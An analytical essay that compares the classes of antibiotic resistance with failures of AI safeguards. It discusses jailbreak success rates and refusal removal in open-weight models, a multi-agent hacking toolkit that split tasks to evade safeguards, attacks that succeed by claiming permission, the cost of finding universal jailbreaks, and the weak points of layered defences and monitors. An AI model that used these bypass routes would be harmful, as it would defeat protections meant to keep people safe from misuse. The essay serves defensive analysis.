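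A biofilm protects its cells because its sticky material slows some drugs and traps others, cells deep inside are short of food and become dormant, and many cells make more pumps. It therefore combines reduced accumulation with tolerance and persistence. *The architecture and behavioral phenotype of microbial cells housed in citadel-like biofilms* calls this resilience an emergent property, arising from the community's structure and collective behaviour.

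The Talos logs contain a possible counterpart to a biofilm, in that the arrangement of the group seems to matter more than any one member. A hacking toolkit called Hephaestus divided its operations among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that safeguards had intervened.

The protection works differently, however. Bacteria that leave a biofilm often become susceptible again, according to *Translating microbial knowledge into clinical biofilm therapies*, although *Low levels of the second messenger c-di-GMP enhance tolerance and resistance* gives evidence that newly released cells of one species can remain hard to kill. A single harmless-looking request from Hephaestus would probably get through just as easily without the others. The group only hides what the requests are for, so bypass describes this better than a biofilm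 does.

### What a gap shows

Chemists once used gaps in the periodic table to predict undiscovered elements. They could do this because the properties of elements follow a regular pattern, from which they could infer roughly what was missing. No known pattern of that kind connects bacteria with requests to a chatbot, so an empty place in the microbial comparison doesn't support the same kind of prediction.

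Bacterial pumps have uses besides resisting antibiotics. Siasat and Blair note that *E. coli* uses its main pump to remove bile salts and fatty acids. A request to an AI has nothing similar to remove, so the existence of pumps is no reason to expect an undiscovered attack that works like one. By Hesse's standard, that prediction would require the same pattern of causes in both fields. Likewise, the success of persuasion against AI safeguards doesn't suggest that bacteria have an equivalent, so both gaps are limits of the comparison.

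Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* warns that whoever shapes the story about a new threat controls the response to it, and that overreacting can draw resources away from more pressing dangers. A developer who spent months preparing for a counterpart to efflux that doesn't exist would be overreacting in this way, especially if attackers could still get past the safeguard just by claiming to have permission.

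Some gaps weaken the carry-over view more than others. Tolerance and persistence lie outside the four classes, so the view doesn't require counterparts for them. Biofilms partly rely on reduced accumulation, but they are a setting in which several mechanisms work together, not a separate class. Efflux falls within the four classes, but its class still has a counterpart because lost instructions correspond to poor entry. Persuasion is a more serious problem for the view because a useful classification must also cover the known failures, and Talos's logs suggest that real attackers often succeed with little more than an unsupported claim.

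## Whether the class of a failure predicts its remedy and its cost

A classification that has no category for persuasion could still be useful if it helped developers repair the failures it does cover. In medicine, the class of resistance often indicates a treatment, and if the carry-over view is right, the class of a safeguard failure should indicate a repair. The class usually does suggest a sensible repair, but it is a poor guide to how well that repair will work. The mechanism with the best helper drugs corresponds to the safeguard failure that developers find hardest to fix.

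### Drugs that rescue other drugs

Clavulanic acid, which doctors give with amoxicillin, does little harm to bacteria by itself. Pharmacologists call such a helper an adjuvant. *Antibiotic adjuvants* sorts many of them by the resistance they counter. Sulbactam, avibactam and relebactam block beta-lactamases, as clavulanic acid does. Other compounds block efflux pumps or let more of the antibiotic through the membrane.

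The class narrows the choice of adjuvant but does not determine it. Clavulanic acid blocks many of the beta-lactamases that use serine, but not NDM-1, which uses zinc. Chemists can also counter inactivation by changing the drug instead of adding an adjuvant. They modified an older aminoglycoside to make amikacin, which many of the enzymes that disable gentamicin cannot attack.

The AI counterpart of inactivation is further training that removes a model's refusals. An equivalent of clavulanic acid would stop such training from undoing refusals, but nobody has a reliable one for models with public weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 systems over two years, and reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that basic techniques cheaply remove refusals from these models. According to the published summary of *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by Davies, a researcher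 at the institute, they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed models.

Clavulanic acid works because the doctor decides what the patient is given. But the person running a downloaded model controls what is added to it and can remove a second safeguard as easily as the first. Kabir and Tiganj's reminder to reflect on safety helps little, because someone who has removed a model's refusals is unlikely to add the reminder.

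A more promising approach is to leave harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the information the safeguard was meant to protect. The institute reports early evidence that this can work without damaging harmless abilities, though it is unclear how precise or effective it would be in practice. This resembles a vaccine more than an adjuvant, because it reduces the need for treatment instead of making an existing treatment work again.

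The outlook is better when a company runs the model and lets customers train it further, because the company can keep its filters in place even if that training weakens or removes the model's refusals. Both cases count as inactivation, so a developer also has to know who controls the system.

### New drugs for changed targets

When a target has changed, chemists can look for a drug that fits the new version. Ceftaroline, a newer beta-lactam, binds well to PBP2a, the extra wall-building enzyme that protects MRSA from older beta-lactams. Tigecycline, a modified tetracycline, still works against many bacteria that make the protective protein TetM. Redesigning the drug worked in both cases even though they are hard to classify, so the disputed labels made little practical difference.

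The matching AI remedy is to train the model on a wider range of disguises. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, using other models to generate attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of jailbreak prompts that Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused without help from filters:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
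| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

These figures exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models. Almost any new drug would look impressive beside an old one if a laboratory tested both only on bacteria resistant to the old one. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra can't have memorised them all. But the published table combines the two halves, and a separate figure for the unfamiliar attacks would have been more informative.

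The wider coverage also blocked more harmless requests. SecureBio, an outside tester, tried both models with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. Broad-spectrum antibiotics have a similar drawback, since they also kill harmless bacteria in the gut.

OpenAI did not sort its prompts by mechanism, so its results can't show whether wider training helps with disguise in particular. Chua and colleagues' HARC training is better evidence that a diagnosis can predict a result, because on small models it helped least where recognition of harm was weak.

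### Defences modelled on immune memory

Wider training depends on someone thinking of the disguise beforehand. Two research groups have instead tried to copy immune memory, so that a system learns from the attacks it meets. In their designs, the AI system corresponds to the patient rather than the drug.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Immunization*, gave small open models a detector that checks each answer for signs of a successful jailbreak. When the detector flags an answer, the system stores the request with a refusal and briefly trains the model on the stored examples. It mixes in ordinary questions so the model does not refuse everything. The training changes only the model's later layers, while the detector reads an earlier one, so learning to refuse does not interfere with detection.

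One image-based attack succeeded every time against an unprotected model. With the new defence, it succeeded 1.4% of the time over the whole test and never in the second half, after the model had learned from fewer than ten examples. After 500 examples of a different attack, the first one still failed every time.

The protection was narrow, though. The harder of two attacks still succeeded 84.3% of the time against a model trained only against the simpler one, compared with 99.8% against a model trained against neither. Training against the harder attack gave full protection against the simpler one. Biological immunity is often specific too, which is why a measles vaccine doesn't prevent flu. The researchers counted any answer that didn't start with a stock refusal as a successful attack, so their figures measure refusal, not how harmful the answers were.

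*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) leaves the model unchanged and stores the memory in a separate guard. The guard keeps a record of the internal activity that past attacks and harmless prompts produced, and compares each new prompt with the closest examples. One AI agent then drafts an answer and another checks it.

The abstract gives an accuracy of 98%, but the detailed results are lower. Average accuracy over six kinds of attack ranged from about 70% to 93% depending on the model, and accuracy on one kind of disguise fell as low as 19%. These scores are also exactly what tests containing only attacks would produce, so we can't tell from them how often the guard blocks harmless requests. Separate tests that included harmless prompts produced few false alarms.

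The evidence that memory helped is mixed. Detection improved over ten rounds of attacks, but stayed flat when the guard could not store new examples. On Llama 2, however, average accuracy was about 70% with the comparison to remembered examples and 71% without it. Removing the drafting and checking steps instead lowered accuracy to 50%, so those two steps seem to have contributed most to accuracy.

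### Divided tasks and lost instructions

When a microbe bypasses a blocked step, doctors can block another step in the same process. Bactrim combines trimethoprim with sulfamethoxazole, a sulfonamide, and the two drugs block different enzymes in the folate pathway. A bacterium with a substitute for one enzyme still has to cope without the other. It can overcome both drugs if it has both substitutes, as the calf strain that Ren and colleagues analysed probably could.

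When someone divides a harmful task into permitted requests, the class of failure points clearly to a remedy, which is to examine the requests together. OpenAI's planning for Astra covers users who combine allowed steps across sessions, accounts and tools. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI has widened what its monitors take into account for high-risk users to catch misuse that spans several conversations. It can also restrict or ban accounts. OpenAI has not published figures on how many divided tasks this monitoring catches.

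Monitoring can't help when the user moves to another company's model, so the remedy has to cover the whole industry. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI proposes an industry-wide minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use.

No efflux inhibitor has become a standard treatment for bacterial infections, although these drugs are the obvious remedy for reduced accumulation. One pump exports many drugs, so blocking it could in principle restore several at once. *Bibliometric insights into the most influential papers on antibiotic adjuvants* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) noted that beta-lactamase inhibitors had reached patients while other combinations of antibiotics and adjuvants were still in trials. Toxicity is a large part of the problem with efflux inhibitors. Some experimental ones stop the flow of protons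 that powers the pump, and human cells depend on proton flow too. The inhibitor and the antibiotic must also reach the infection together and stay there for a similar time.

The AI counterpart of efflux, the loss of an instruction, has been much easier to fix, as Wang and colleagues showed with a separate list of instructions. An engineer can rewrite the software that lost the instruction, but a doctor can't rewrite a bacterium's pumps. So medicine's adjuvants work best against inactivation and worst against efflux, while AI developers can restore a lost instruction but can't protect the refusals in a model that anyone can retrain.

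### When two layers fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards, and the standard argument for doing so is multiplication. Suppose that two layers each miss 1% of attacks and that their misses are independent. The share of attacks that gets past both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01%. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* applies the same reasoning to five layers that each stop 90% of attacks. Only 0.001% get through all five, if the layers fail independently.

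Now suppose that half of each layer's misses share one cause, such as a disguise that neither layer can read. Those attacks make up 0.5% of the total and get past both layers every time. The remaining misses are still independent and add almost nothing:

0.005 + (0.005 × 0.005) ≈ 0.005

The pair now misses about 0.5% of attacks, 50 times as many as before. Someone trying attacks at random would need about 200 attempts on average to get through, instead of 10,000. Under the same assumption, the share of attacks that gets through the five layers rises from 0.001% to about 5%, and a sixth layer with the same weakness would not lower it.

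A single bacterial pump can weaken both drugs in a combination. If a patient takes a beta-lactam and a quinolone, a mutation in one drug's target leaves the other drug working, but the AcrAB-TolC pump exports both. A bacterium that makes more of this pump becomes less susceptible to both drugs, even though their targets are different.

The microbial classes may be most useful for choosing which safeguards to combine. A developer could list the classes of failure that defeat each layer and avoid relying on two layers defeated by the same class. For example, an input filter and a refusal-trained model that both judge one message at a time will both miss a task split across several messages, even if they were trained differently. Monitoring the whole account would add more protection than a third safeguard that reads single messages.

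OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. It does not report how often an attack that defeats one also defeats the other, and this arithmetic depends on that rate. Separate training may also not be enough, because some of OpenAI's classifiers read the main model's internal activity. If a disguise keeps the harm from appearing in that activity, the model and the classifier could both miss it. At least some of the misses must differ, though, since Cunningham and colleagues' probe improved on a text filter alone.

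Layers also have to withstand repeated attempts. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in every one of a set number of attacks. If the attempts were independent, a model that resisted each attack 99% of the time would resist all of 100 attacks only about 37% of the time.

### What resistance costs

Resistance can put a microbe at a disadvantage when no drug is present, which microbiologists call a fitness cost. For example, an altered enzyme may work more slowly, or a pump may use energy that the cell could have used for growth. If resistant cells leave 5% fewer descendants than susceptible ones in each generation, then after 100 generations the ratio of resistant to susceptible cells falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its starting value. Reducing the use of a drug might therefore make resistance fade.

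However, a second mutation may restore most of the lost growth while leaving the resistance in place. If it cut the disadvantage from 5% to 0.5%, the ratio of resistant to susceptible microbes would still be about 61% of its starting value after 100 generations. Some bacteria avoid the disadvantage when the drug is absent, such as those that make Erm only in its presence, and some resistance mutations barely slow growth. This helps explain why cutting back on antibiotics doesn't reliably reverse resistance.

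AI researchers have found a similar effect in jailbreaks and call it the jailbreak tax. A complicated jailbreak can distract the model enough to make its answers worse. If the tax were always high, a successful attacker would get only a weakened model, which developers could count as extra protection.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested this hope at Anthropic. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and had the models answer five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encoded the text, and the other nine used methods such as role play. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, not from academic papers. For each jailbreak the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They then calculated

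loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

A model that normally answers 80% of questions correctly, but only 60% when jailbroken, has lost 25%.

Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when allowed to think the longest. Losses were larger on questions that needed reasoning than on those that tested recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because there were only five sets of questions.

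Much of the gap between the models came from the encoded jailbreaks, because Opus 4.5 could decode text that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that left the text readable lowered the performance of every model more capable than Haiku by less than 10%.

The class of a failure therefore predicts something about its cost. Disguise was the costly class, as one would expect if an altered target still has to work. But a microbe has to evolve its own way of offsetting the cost, whereas developers reduce the cost of disguise for attackers whenever they make a model better at reading difficult text.

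The most effective attack in the study, which a computer had optimised against Anthropic's filter, reduced accuracy by less than 5% on the three models that the filter protected. It got 92–100% of 25 harmful requests to those models past the filter. Versions that evaded the filter more thoroughly did no more damage to the answers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not assume that jailbreaks make a model much less capable when they write a safety case, the documented argument that a model is safe enough to release.

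The evidence on longer tasks is less clear. In a preliminary test with the model working as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even though the model was a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. But the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the UK institute's jailbreaks worked throughout long cybersecurity tasks and appeared to leave the model's test performance intact.

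Bypass has a different drawback for the attacker, because someone who switches to an unguarded model is limited to what that model can do. The UK institute estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months.

Even a heavy jailbreak tax would not make jailbreaks die out the way a fitness cost can make resistance die out. A bacterium with a resistance mutation carries it all the time, but someone can use a jailbreak only for forbidden requests and make other requests without it.

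### How long a universal jailbreak takes to find

An attacker also has to find a jailbreak that works. The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort in hours of expert work, and has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The table also includes Davies's comparison of types of misuse on a single model, and a 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that The Decoder reported.

| System | Type of misuse | Expert time |
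|---|---|---|
| A leading model | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Another leading model, released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| One model, tested on two types of misuse | Biology | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |

The 10-minute biology attack used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour one required a new jailbreak. The rows do not form a trend, because the models and types of misuse differ. Davies calls expert time a rough measure and says the institute's attacks have become more sophisticated as defences have improved. A safeguard that took six hours to break in 2026 may therefore be stronger than one that took six hours a year earlier.

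After the six-hour attack, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Penligent reports that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with a toolkit that automatically recombines known techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

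That seems to conflict with the institute's quick successes against GPT-5.6. The most likely explanation is that the institute's experts could invent new attacks, while FAR.AI's toolkit relied on known ones. OpenAI had also fixed the jailbreaks that the institute reported before the model's release.

Neither measure identifies the mechanism, and the developer's effort seems to affect the result more. The institute found, using data from a public attack competition, that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Davies attributes the large gains to targeted investment in filters and training, which is also why the same model could take five hours to jailbreak for biology but only ten minutes for other harms.
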